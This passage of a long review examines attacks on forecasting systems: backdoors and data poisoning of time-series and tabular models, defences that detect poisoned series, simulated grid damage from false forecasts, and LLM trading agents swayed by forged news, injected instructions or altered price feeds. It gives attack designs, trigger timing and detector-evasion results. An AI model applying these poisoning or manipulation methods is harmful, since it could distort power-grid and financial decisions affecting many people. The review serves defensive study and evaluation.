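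BackTime's target always starts immediately after the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TDBA, in which the trigger also determines when the target appears, with a different delay for each series. An attacker could use it to make false congestion appear on one road now and on another an hour later. TDBA poisons the same shares of time steps and series as BackTime. The table shows average errors for three types of model, in each dataset's own units. A smaller distance from the target means a more successful attack.

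| Data | Attack | Error on clean data | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | BackTime | 10.69 | 23.22 |
| Weather | TDBA, graph version | 10.81 | 3.68 |
| Weather | TDBA, inverse version | 15.63 | 3.48 |
| Traffic | BackTime | 17.53 | 22.04 |
| Traffic | Copied past readings | 17.82 | 18.61 |
| Traffic | TDBA, graph version | 18.32 | 17.21 |

On weather data, TDBA came much closer to its target than BackTime, but the test used random delays, which BackTime cannot encode in its triggers. On traffic data, TDBA did only slightly better than a simple method whose trigger is the readings that preceded a similar pattern in the past.

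Obioma and colleagues found that TDBA's trigger raised the success rate of poisoned models by 18.5 percentage points, but raised that of models trained on clean data by 20.7 points. Much of its effect may therefore have come from changing the live input, as in the load-forecasting experiments, rather than from a learned backdoor. BackTime's trigger raised the success rate of clean models by 11.5 points, so most of its effect came from poisoning.

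BackTime and TDBA forecast only 12 steps ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to as many as 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. Most of its tests used 96 steps, with six types of model and seven datasets. BadTime's average distance from the target was 0.288 on normalised data. BackTime's was 0.673, close to the 0.72 or so for clean models that saw no trigger, so BackTime hardly worked at this forecast length. BadTime raised the error on clean data by only 0.7%, and it remained effective when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training samples.

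The BadTime attacker has more power than someone who can only poison data. The attacker runs the outside company that trains the model on the victim's archive, and so can make training emphasize the poisoned samples. In a test on one electricity dataset, replacing the attacker's training objective with an ordinary one raised the distance from the attacker's target from 0.312 to 0.561, compared with 0.781 for a clean model. More than half of the attack's effect in this test therefore depended on control over the training procedure.

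The victim still has its own clean archive and can use it to retrain the model it receives. Retraining on 5% of the archive removed 18 to 52% of the backdoor, depending on the dataset, and retraining on half of it removed 86 to 95%. Xiang and colleagues point out that a company retraining on half of its data repeats much of the work it was paying someone else to do.

### Removing a backdoor before or during training

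Most defences against backdoors come from image classification. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting and found that none worked well without clean data. Some look for suspicious samples, but each sample covers all the series, and the 70% that are unpoisoned hide the poisoned ones. Others rely on the model learning poisoned samples at a different speed from clean ones, but in forecasting this difference disappeared within the first few rounds of training.

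TimeGuard, their own defence, evaluates each series separately. It begins training with the parts of the archive that look most reliable and gradually adds more. On average, it kept forecasts 1.96 times as far from the attacker's target as the best older defence did, while the error on clean data stayed within 5% of the undefended model's. Distance from the target is an incomplete measure, though, because a forecast far from the target can still be wrong.

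SafeTime, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, cleans the archive before training. It looks for unusual movements that recur within a series or appear in several series together, and compares them with the same time of day on other days to avoid flagging the morning rush hour as an attack. It then replaces all the continuations in a suspicious series with estimates from the other series. The trigger may stay in the archive, but an ordinary continuation now follows it.

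| Attack | Defence | Success with trigger | Effect of trigger (points) | Change in error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | None | 79.5% | 64.4 | – |
| BackTime | TimeGuard | 31.1% | 18.1 | +3.9% |
| BackTime | SafeTime | 13.8% | 1.3 | −8.0% |
| TDBA | None | 54.0% | 18.5 | – |
| TDBA | TimeGuard | 55.1% | 21.1 | +6.2% |
| TDBA | SafeTime | 32.0% | 3.0 | −3.9% |

SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 poisoned series in these tests and wrongly flagged 124 others. It found 99.8% of the series poisoned with TDBA, which Liu, Liu and colleagues had called stealthy because a general-purpose anomaly detector did no better than chance against it.

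This study also tested SafeTime against an attacker who knows the defence and can try out false data against it, which most tests of detectors for live inputs do not include. The attacker varied the false continuations in several ways, and SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 poisoned series. In the main versions of this test, the trigger's effect was between 61 and 95 percentage points before SafeTime cleaned the archive and at most 1.5 points afterwards.

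The exception was a single electricity series that SafeTime never flagged. When the attacker poisoned only that series and left the other 95 alone, the trigger still had an effect of 50 to 56 points after the defence. This would be a poor result for someone trying to distort a whole region's forecasts, but it could be enough for someone targeting one large customer.

SafeTime also needs other series that are mostly untampered and closely related to the suspicious one. Data from electricity customers and traffic sensors meet this condition fairly well. But in an untampered weather archive, SafeTime flagged eight of the 21 variables, which raised the error by 4.4%. After another type of attack, the cleaned weather archive tripled the error on ordinary data. A utility that keeps only one series for its total load would have no other series from which to rebuild it.

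### One forged row in the context

A tabular foundation model, like its time-series counterpart, can work without further training. It predicts the outcome of a new case from its context data, a table of past cases with known outcomes. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested two such models, TabICL and TabPFN, on 30 datasets, with tables of up to 2,400 rows. The attacker knew the details of the new case and replaced a few rows of the table with exact copies of that case that carried the wrong outcome.

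One forged row, a copy of the target case with a false outcome, reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three forged rows reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the correct outcome reversed almost none, so the false outcome caused the errors. Predictions for other cases hardly changed, so a company monitoring the model's overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

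TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote among the rows, so the weights show how one row can have so much influence. When a single forged row reversed the prediction, that row received 31% of the weight on average, which was not enough to decide the vote alone. But adding it also raised the weight of genuine rows with the wrong outcome from 11% to 45%.

Models trained on the same forged tables were not necessarily safer. One forged row reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those by CatBoost, another tree-based method, but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. The main difference is that evidence lasts longer in a trained model, which keeps the influence of a false row after someone deletes it. TabICL and TabPFN read the table when they make a prediction and keep nothing, so if the attacker then deletes the forged row, the table looks normal and a repeat of the prediction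 gives the right answer. Only a log of the context used for each prediction would show the forged row.

Alparslan also tested a simple check for rows that duplicate the new case. It caught every forged row and wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary cases. An attacker could evade it by changing the copy slightly, but Alparslan did not measure how well such near-copies work.

These experiments tested classification with only two possible outcomes. A load forecast is a number, so a forged record would usually make it somewhat too high or too low. If one false day showed 1,400 megawatts, the other days all showed 1,000, and the forecaster gave the false day the same 31% of the weight, the forecast would be 124 megawatts too high. Alparslan cites a proof by Anwar and colleagues that one altered row can force any numerical prediction, but the proof applies to a much simpler model than those in commercial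 use.

The risk may be greater for forecasters that retrieve only the most relevant records or news items. Alparslan notes that a search for similar records is certain to select a forged record that exactly copies the query, and that fewer genuine records are then left to offset it, although these are the most similar ones. PJM's search for past days with similar weather works on the same principle, and trading agents that read false news face a related problem. The results for TabICL and TabPFN do not show how large the error would be in any of these systems.

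### Could an outsider change enough data?

How feasible it is to create a lasting bias depends on how the attacker reaches the archive. Poisoning 5% of four years of hourly load data means altering 73 days of readings, and poisoning 40% means altering more than 19 months. A man-in-the-middle attacker on the live feed would have to send false readings for all that time without anyone comparing them with bills or neighbouring meters. Someone who can write to the stored archive could make the same changes in one session. An outsider would first have to break into the company's network, and a protected backup copy could expose the changes later.

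The standard backdoor poisons only 3% of time steps, but this still takes a lot of work. In the electricity tests, it meant about 470 poisoning events on each of 96 customers' meters, or roughly half a million false readings. BackTime's effect fell from 81 percentage points to 8 when Obioma and colleagues poisoned the same 107 traffic sensors at different moments instead of together. An outsider tampering with meters one by one would probably struggle to achieve this scale and timing. The attacker would also need to place the trigger in the live feed later, perhaps after the utility had replaced the model.

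A company that supplies training data or trains models for others could poison the data much more easily, because it handles the whole archive at once. So could someone who publishes a dataset that many forecasters download, the situation Liu, Liu and colleagues have in mind for TDBA. Researchers have also designed a backdoor for forecasts in local electricity distribution networks, where a few meters make up more of the total. A utility that trains its own model on its own metering archive is a much less likely victim.

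Poisoning context data requires the fewest changes, since a single row may be enough. The attacker still needs permission to write to the right table and must know the case in advance. These requirements rule out most outsiders when only a utility's own systems fill the table. The attack is more realistic where many people enter records as part of their normal work, as in a clinic, or where the forecaster collects text from public websites.

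## Simulations of what a false forecast does to a power grid

Several research groups have fed false forecasts into a simulated power grid and calculated the extra cost, or how often the operator has to disconnect customers. In one of these simulations, an error of less than 1% stops part of a network from restarting after a blackout. Operators of real grids have handled errors of 10% without disconnecting anyone. Much of the difference arises because the simulated operators can make so few corrections.

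### From forecast to action

Grid operators have to match generation to demand at every moment, but some power plants need hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which plants will run. This step is called unit commitment. They use a program to look for the cheapest set of plants that can meet the forecast demand, given what each plant costs to start, how long it must stay on or off, and how fast it can change its output. They also keep some running plants below full output as a reserve against plant failures and forecast errors.

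On the day itself, a second program sets the output of the running plants every few minutes. This step, economic dispatch, works from the actual load, so it corrects any forecast error that the running plants can cover. If they cannot cover it, the operator can start plants that can be running within minutes, buy power from neighbouring grids or pay large customers to use less. As a last resort, the operator can use load shedding, disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

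A forecast that is too high leaves too many plants running. The operator can turn them down, but not below each plant's minimum output, and can't recover the money spent starting them. A forecast that is too low is harder to correct, especially if the operator notices late. Errors are hardest to correct after a blackout, when the operator reconnects the network in stages with few generators and almost no reserve.

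### A temperature feed that reads 3°F low

Suppose that demand on a hot afternoon will be 20,000 megawatts and that each degree Fahrenheit adds 300 megawatts of air conditioning. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only illustrative. If the temperature feed reads 3°F low, the forecast is 900 megawatts too low, at 19,100. The operator holds 3% of the forecast as reserve, or 573 megawatts. With no other plants that can start in time,

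shortfall = error − reserve = 900 − 573 = 327 MW

Suppose also that the peak lasts two hours, that emergency power costs $100 per megawatt-hour more than power arranged the day before, and that each megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers $10,000. If the feed reads 3°F high instead, the operator starts 900 megawatts of plant it doesn't need, at a cost of $50 per megawatt. The plant then runs for eight hours at its minimum output, 40% of capacity, and each megawatt-hour costs $20 more than the power it displaces.

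| Forecast error | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 900 MW too low, no fast-starting plants | 327 MW of load shed for two hours | $6,650,000 |
| 900 MW too low, 327 MW of fast-starting plants | No load shed | $180,000 |
| 900 MW too high | Unneeded plants run for eight hours | $103,000 |

All three forecasts are wrong by 4.5%, but the first costs about 65 times as much as the last. The reserve covers the whole error until the feed reads about 1.9°F low. Beyond that, every further degree disconnects more customers. Even a smaller error uses up reserve that the operator may need if a plant fails.

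The $10,000 is close to prices in a real shortage. In 2017, the rules set the market price at A$14,000 per megawatt-hour during load shedding, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's report *Price above $5000/MWh*. The direction of the forecast error depends on the season. In winter, a temperature feed that reads low makes the operator expect more heating and start too many plants.

### Simulated load shedding with Swiss data

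Chen and colleagues used the false temperatures from their load-forecasting experiment to simulate the effect on a simplified Swiss grid. The grid had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, a 3% reserve and no limits on power lines. The operator committed generators using the false forecast and then dispatched them to meet the true load.

When temperatures were wrong by up to 4°F, the operator had to shed load on 19 or 22 of 70 days, depending on the attack method. On at least 60 days, the committed generators could not change their output fast enough to follow the load. Chen and colleagues don't report that figure for true temperatures, so it is unclear how many of these ramping failures the attack caused.

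When the attacker raised the forecast instead, small changes added little beyond start-up costs. Larger changes sometimes raised a day's bill by between a sixth and a fifth, adding four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000.

The generators in this grid are so large that a modest forecast error can change whether an entire generator runs. In one example, the false forecast was over 1,000 megawatts too low at midday, so the operator left a 1,500-megawatt generator off. Customers then lost power because the simulation doesn't allow changes to the day-ahead schedule. A real operator would have seen the load rising during the morning. Switzerland also gets more than half its electricity from hydropower, much of which can start within minutes.

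*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* adds line limits and separate load forecasts for different places. On a 14-bus test grid, an attacker who knew the network's layout and could change temperature data by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single load caused shedding on more than 40 days. With true temperatures, the operator never shed load.

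This grid's capacity was over 1.5 times its yearly peak demand, so at least a third of the capacity was surplus at any time, although line limits might have kept some of that surplus from the places that needed it. As in the first study, the operator could not start more plants during the day. Both studies count days with load shedding rather than the amount of load shed, so a day when a few homes lose power for an hour counts as much as a day with a major blackout.

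### Aiming at cost instead of error

A false price forecast can cost a factory more when its average is correct than when its average is too high. Suppose a factory can run either at night, when power costs €40 per megawatt-hour, or in the evening, when it costs €90. If an attacker raises both forecast prices by €30, the factory still runs at night and loses nothing. If the attacker swaps the two prices, the average forecast stays the same, but the factory runs in the evening and pays €50 more per megawatt-hour.

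In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) used German electricity prices to simulate a factory that shifts its production to cheap hours. The attacker knew the parameters of the factory's price-forecasting model and altered its inputs, such as wind forecasts and the previous day's prices. One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible, while another tried to make cheap hours look expensive and expensive hours look cheap. The first attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large as those from the second, but the second cost the factory more.

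Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye how large the changes could be before a person would notice them. When the changes stayed within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of what it saved by shifting production. The most flexible factory saved 8.3% of its electricity bill without an attack, so the attack cost it less than 1% of the bill. When the changes were five times as large, the upside-down forecast wiped out its savings. The test covered only November 2024, but changes that were hard to see did little damage even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

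Other researchers have designed attacks to raise the cost of running the grid. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes one that changes the weather data behind renewable-energy forecasts to maximise the grid's costs and carbon emissions. In a simulation in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025), false figures for solar output alone raised operating costs by $3,250 an hour, or 2.4%, and led to 34 megawatts of load shedding. When the attacker also falsified the loads, costs rose by $24,100 an hour, or 18%, and the operator shed 126 megawatts. An attacker who reaches only one feed may therefore do much less damage than one who can coordinate false data in several.

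### A backdoor in local networks

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that forecast local resources such as solar and wind power. Their method, GridTroj, searches for the time of day when a false forecast would cost the network operator most, and for a realistic false pattern to insert at that time.

GridTroj was tested on standard local networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. In voltage control, the operator tries to limit the energy lost in the lines and keep voltages within 5% of their normal value. In economic dispatch, the operator schedules batteries and buys power as cheaply as possible. A combined task adds electric vehicle charging. The table compares the results, averaged over the four networks, with those of an operator who knows the future exactly. For voltage control, "cost" means energy losses plus a penalty for bad voltages.

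| Task | Extra cost, no attack | Extra cost, BackTime | Extra cost, GridTroj | Voltage violations, no attack | Voltage violations, GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined | 3.1% | 17.2% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The rise in dispatch cost is more serious than the 87.3% figure for line losses, because line losses are only a small part of the cost of electricity. GridTroj added 18.5% to dispatch cost when it chose the false pattern for the cost it would cause, and 13.6% without this planning step. Voltage violations became several times more common but stayed below 1% on average.

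Chen, Xie and colleagues also conclude that backdoors generally do more damage than changes to the live input. Their comparison does not establish this, because the earlier live-input attack used a different forecasting model, and they don't report how that model performs without an attack.

In one example, on the 33-bus network, the false forecast overstated solar power, so the operator did not charge the batteries enough beforehand and had to buy power at peak prices. When the simulation was set up so that the operator could limit vehicle charging at any moment, the error only added costs and slowed some charging. Without that control, the program found no way to run the network within its limits.

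The attacker in these tests could see the results of the operator's planning program, which few outsiders could see. Two general-purpose detectors did no better than chance against the poisoned data. The researchers did not test GridTroj against SafeTime, the defence that caught TDBA.

### Restarting a network after a blackout

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a blackout on a modified 123-bus network that faults had split into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own. Each microgrid had one grid-forming inverter, which turns power from a source such as a battery into alternating current and sets the local voltage and frequency. Most of the other power came from grid-following inverters, which work only when a voltage is already present.

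A planning program used load forecasts to decide what to reconnect in each of up to four stages, and how much power each grid-following inverter should supply. The attacker distorted the forecasts for seven buses by changing a few weather values in a 72-hour record. Chao and colleagues then checked whether the plan worked with the true loads. The table gives the smallest number of changes that made the plan fail.

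| Microgrid | Weather values changed | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

Small errors caused these failures. In a run with eight changed values, the plan for microgrid 4 was based on a load of 2,822 kilowatts at the second stage, but the true load was 2,844, a difference of 22 kilowatts, or 0.8%. The output of the grid-following inverters was fixed, so the grid-forming inverter had to supply the difference. It had covered a similar gap in the first stage, when the simulation did not yet limit how fast its output could change.

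Chao and colleagues attribute the failure to this ramp limit, but their totals do not fully explain it. The inverter would have been using less than half its capacity, and its output would have fallen by 10.5 kilowatts between the two stages with either load. The cause may have been a limit on one of the three phases, the separate circuits that carry the current.

The study also assumes that the forecasts are accurate without an attack. The untampered forecasts for all of Switzerland were wrong by 1.5 to 1.7% on average, and a small network just after a blackout is harder to predict because heaters, fridges and other appliances all switch on at once. In the simulation, homes reconnected in the morning at first draw 2.33 times their normal load, and the surge fades over about half an hour. Forecasting that load to within 0.8% would be remarkable even with true weather data.

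A plan with so little margin would probably fail even without an attacker. The researchers suggest letting the grid-following inverters supply more power early on so that the grid-forming one keeps room to adjust, which would also help with ordinary errors.

### Large errors in real grids

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the United States. Most load forecasts in the affected area were too low. The average error on 23 and 24 December was just under 10%, according to *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact*, a summary by MRO, a regional reliability organisation. The summary attributes the errors to inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in how people used electricity and a lack of past data on such cold during a holiday.

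Forecast errors of about the same relative size had different results at PJM and Duke during Winter Storm Elliott. PJM's forecast of its peak was about 10% too low, but PJM had what its officials believed to be surplus generation and kept the grid running, Utility Dive reported. *Winter Storm Elliott*, a review by the consultancy ScottMadden, puts PJM's error at about 8,000 megawatts and Duke Energy Carolinas' error at around 10%. Duke's two grids in the Carolinas disconnected 1,900 megawatts of load at their worst points, according to Power Magazine.

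The main difference was how much generation was available. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the US energy regulator and the body responsible for grid reliability, found that 90,500 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment. Operators in the south-east shed more than 5,400 megawatts of load in total. The low forecasts made preparation harder, but better forecasts would not have brought frozen power plants back into service.

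South Australia had a smaller shortage in a heatwave on 8 February 2017. In its *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017), the market operator, AEMO, traces errors in its demand forecast to errors in the temperature forecasts. Demand peaked at 3,085 megawatts. At six in the evening, wind farms were producing about 100 megawatts, roughly half of what the four o'clock forecast had shown for the next half-hour. A 165-megawatt gas unit stood idle, and its owner said it needed four hours to start. AEMO ordered 100 megawatts of load shedding to relieve an overloaded power line from the neighbouring state, but an error in the local network company's system disconnected about 300 megawatts.

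The regulator, AER, concluded that better forecasts of demand and wind might have given AEMO other options, such as ordering the idle unit to start. This is the closest real case to the 900-megawatt example. The forecast error was modest, but by the time it was clear, it was too late to start enough generation.

### Corrections missing from the simulations

The Swiss and 14-bus simulations include a reserve but no operator who looks at the forecast, compares it with another one or starts more plants during the day. Such an operator would probably prevent much of the simulated load shedding but would reduce the extra cost less, because plants that start at short notice are usually expensive.

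Having several forecasts helps only if they use different data. AEMO averaged temperature forecasts from two companies, but both used measurements from the same two weather stations, in Adelaide and at its airport. AEMO's demand models also used those measurements directly. On the day of the load shedding, a sea breeze cooled the airport station from 40.7 to 35.8°C within an hour, and then the heat returned. AEMO does not say that this caused the forecast error. But a false drop of the same size at one station would lower the two stations' average by about 2.5°C, and both companies might include the error in their forecasts.

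Market responses also need time. High prices encourage generators to start and factories to use less, but no extra supply could reach South Australia within the 30 minutes that AEMO had to make the grid secure. Two days later, New South Wales had more warning. AEMO had forecast low reserves three days ahead, according to its *System Event Report New South Wales, 10 February 2017* (2017). It still had to shed load, but did so by cutting 290 megawatts at an aluminium smelter for an hour. AEMO calculates its expected reserves from forecast demand, so a falsely low demand forecast could delay such a warning or prevent it altogether.

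A forecast bias that lasts for months can also lead an operator to use up stored energy that it cannot replace in time. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) examines forecasts that overestimate the water flowing into Brazil's reservoirs, though not because of an attack. The operator uses too much water early on and later has to run expensive thermal plants or shed load. Across 2,000 simulated five-year periods, the biased forecasts led to significantly higher average costs. An attacker could cause the same kind of error by poisoning an inflow model's training archive, without having to make any single day's forecast look strange.

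The simulations may also understate the danger of a well-timed attack, because most of them average over ordinary days or choose days at random. An attacker could wait for a heatwave with several plants out of service. An error that the reserve would normally absorb could then force load shedding, and operators would have good reason to blame the weather.

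## Experiments and market records on false financial data

Because trading programs often place orders without a person's approval, a false input can cost money before anyone notices it. An attacker who alters a data feed can send one firm a price that differs from the exchange's. Everyone else still has the true price, and comparing the feed with a second vendor's would reveal the difference.

False news works differently, because many people and programs read the same story. The market price is correct at first and becomes wrong as they trade on the story. A trader can also move a real price by buying or selling just before the price is used in a contract or a model. Every vendor then reports the same number, because the trades were real.

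### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The fall took two minutes, the Portland Press Herald reported. Oil also fell, while gold and the dollar rose.

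The market recovered almost as fast as it had fallen. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* puts the tweet at 1:08 p.m. and the Dow's full recovery at 1:18. AP issued its written correction at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013). Prices had stopped falling about two minutes earlier, so some traders probably doubted the tweet or had already heard a denial. They could check AP's own news wire, where the message never appeared, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out. Verifying the tweet's source would not have exposed the hoax, because the tweet did come from AP's account.

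Reuters estimated that the fall cut the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, by $136.5 billion, according to KQED. This figure covers all the shares, but most owners kept theirs and lost nothing. The real losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, and must have been far smaller.

Some of those people's shares were sold automatically. Carrier Management (2013) reports that stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price drops to a set level, added to the selling. Trading firms also withdrew their offers to buy, which made the fall worse.

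Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, used the tweet to study firms on the Toronto Stock Exchange that post standing offers to buy and sell. The fastest firms gained relative to slower ones because they cancelled outdated offers sooner and posted new ones first.

Gandel (2013) recalls in *Tweet Retreat* that, about a year before the tweet, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that hackers' false news and automated Twitter accounts would together cause a market crash. The tweet is strong evidence that false news can move a whole market for a few minutes, but weaker evidence about the role of trading programs, because people were reading Twitter too.

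### Trading agents given false prices and records

A trading agent is a program that chooses what to buy and sell on its own. In the newest ones, a language model reads prices and news, and its output becomes a trade order. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that some US brokers, including Robinhood, now let ordinary customers connect such agents to their accounts.

Rizvani and colleagues studied a system that combined a numerical price forecast with a language model's score for the mood of the headlines. They altered one day's headlines in ways that a human reader would not see. In the worst case, this lowered the system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

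*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed US share prices from one October to an agent that started with $5,000 and could choose among about 100 large companies. In one test, the researchers left the prices unchanged but replaced news about some companies with invented reports of crises and breakthroughs.

| Input | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak | Most money in one share |
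|---|---|---|---|
| No added news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39% |
| True news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 80% |
| False news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77% |

The agent earned less than half as much with false news as with true news. But the extra return with true news came from large bets on single shares, and one month is too short to separate skill from luck in such bets.

Yan and colleagues also tested an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps. It earned 5.83% with false news, which they call close to its result on true data. But they don't report running it with true news in the same test, and in two other tests it earned less than 1% on true data. The false news may have helped it, or the difference may be due to chance.

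In another test, a man-in-the-middle attack altered the price feed between the agent and its data source to show Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day, the feed showed both prices back up, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

This shows that the agent relied on its feed, but Yan and colleagues report only its behaviour, not its investment return. The attack was also crude, because any second source of prices would have exposed the false 61% fall in Microsoft's shares.

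The largest loss came from a false record showing that the fixed-sequence agent always owned shares. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, owed more and more borrowed shares as the market rose, and lost 61% of its money. A false record of zero holdings made the other agent keep buying, which raised its return from 7.81% to 9.83%. An attacker would need access to the owner's system to falsify these records.

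### Agents that read a false post

Wang and Saxena studied an attacker who can only post text in public. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US shares. A false news item changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions changed it in only 14% of runs. Two of the false news items, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief admitting to inflating revenue, changed the decision every time on all 15 shares.

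When Wang and Saxena repeated the request 150 times without a false item, the decision never changed, so the effect was not random variation. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of false news from that of adding any text. In a test on one share, however, the arrest story's effect fell from 100% to zero when they removed the named source or the urgent phrasing.

An agent can be right to change its decision after reading the news. If a story about an arrest is true, the agent's owner wants it to sell, and the text alone may not be enough to tell whether the story is true. To measure the cost of false news, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six shares and gave the agent false news throughout. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The table shows the change in the account's final value compared with a run without false news.

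| Share | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

A two-month campaign of false good news left victims richer on average, mostly because the agent bought Micron before it rose. The campaign also exposed them to more risk, increasing the account's largest fall from a peak by 7.9 percentage points. A single false item raised the account's final value by an average of only $30 for good news and $125 for bad.

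The attacker could therefore control many of the agent's decisions but could not determine whether its owner lost money. To profit, the attacker would need money and a broker account to trade ahead of the agent. If many agents read the same post, their orders might also move the price, as in 2013, but the simulation did not include this effect.

More capable models were not much better at resisting false data in these tests. On a smaller set of attacks, false items changed GPT-5's decision 45% of the time and the older GPT-4o's 44% of the time. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these rates may not apply to the best current agents.

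The way researchers present a false item also affects the result. In the main tests, false items were labelled as adversarial. In a separate comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

Dividing the work among several programs reduced the effect of false items in one of two arrangements. When three analyst programs reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trading program, false items changed 9% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent. When the three analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%. All three read the same feed, so neither arrangement checked the facts independently. Wang and Saxena measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary news, so their results do not show whether the more cautious arrangement would also ignore a true report of an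 arrest.

### Moving a price that decides a bet

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, traders collectively give the event a probability of about 30%. In February 2026, the exchange Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price ended a five-minute period no lower than it started.

The contract took both prices from Chainlink, a price oracle (a service that supplies outside data to contracts that run automatically on a blockchain). Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but the contract used only one reading at the closing moment.

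Suppose someone holds N contracts that will win with probability p. Buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds raises the probability to q. The expected gain is

N(q − p) − c

where c is the amount lost by buying Bitcoin quickly and selling it again. If N is 20,000 and the purchase raises the probability from 1% to 34%, the contracts become worth $6,600 more. If the trader buys $2 million of Bitcoin and resells it for 0.05% less, c is $1,000. The trade pays because the contract's value jumps from zero to $1 at a threshold, so a tiny change in Bitcoin's price can decide the whole payout.

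Dai, Jia and Yu, of Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). After the contract's launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%, relative to the rest of the period. The final jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even as when it was nearly decided. In the close bets, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would probably have lasted.

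In August 2026, after press reports about the study, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. If a trader moves the price by Δ for the last s seconds of an average over w seconds, the settlement price moves by

Δ × s / w

A ten-second push therefore has one-sixth of its former effect. The table shows how often the less likely side won in the 79 days before the change and in the 79 days from 14 August. "Burst" means an unusually large final surge of Bitcoin trading in that side's favour.

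| Market's confidence in the favourite | One reading, usual | One reading, burst | Average, usual | Average, burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40.4% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 32.2% | 58.8% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 10.2% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The high win rates under the old rule do not prove manipulation by themselves, because any large burst of buying tends to raise the price, whatever the motive, while the "usual" rate averages over buying and selling. The change in trading is better evidence. Just before the new rule, the final jump was still about 3.3 times as large in close bets as in the others, and afterwards this difference disappeared. Someone buying Bitcoin for another reason would have had no reason to stop when the rule changed.

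A longer contract also discourages traders from pushing Bitcoin's price, because the price has more time to move away from the threshold. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same oracle, but the final trading imbalance rose by only about 7%.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 blockchain accounts. In the 10% of periods with the largest final bursts, these accounts gained $8.2 million over two months. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

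The researchers chose the 821 accounts partly because they had made money in those periods, so some may just have been lucky. The accounts broke even in other periods, but a lucky group would probably have done the same. The same doubt applies to 921 accounts chosen in this way just before the rule change. They made $7.4 million in the 79 days before it and $8,000 in the 79 days after. The trading on Binance is stronger evidence of manipulation than the profits.

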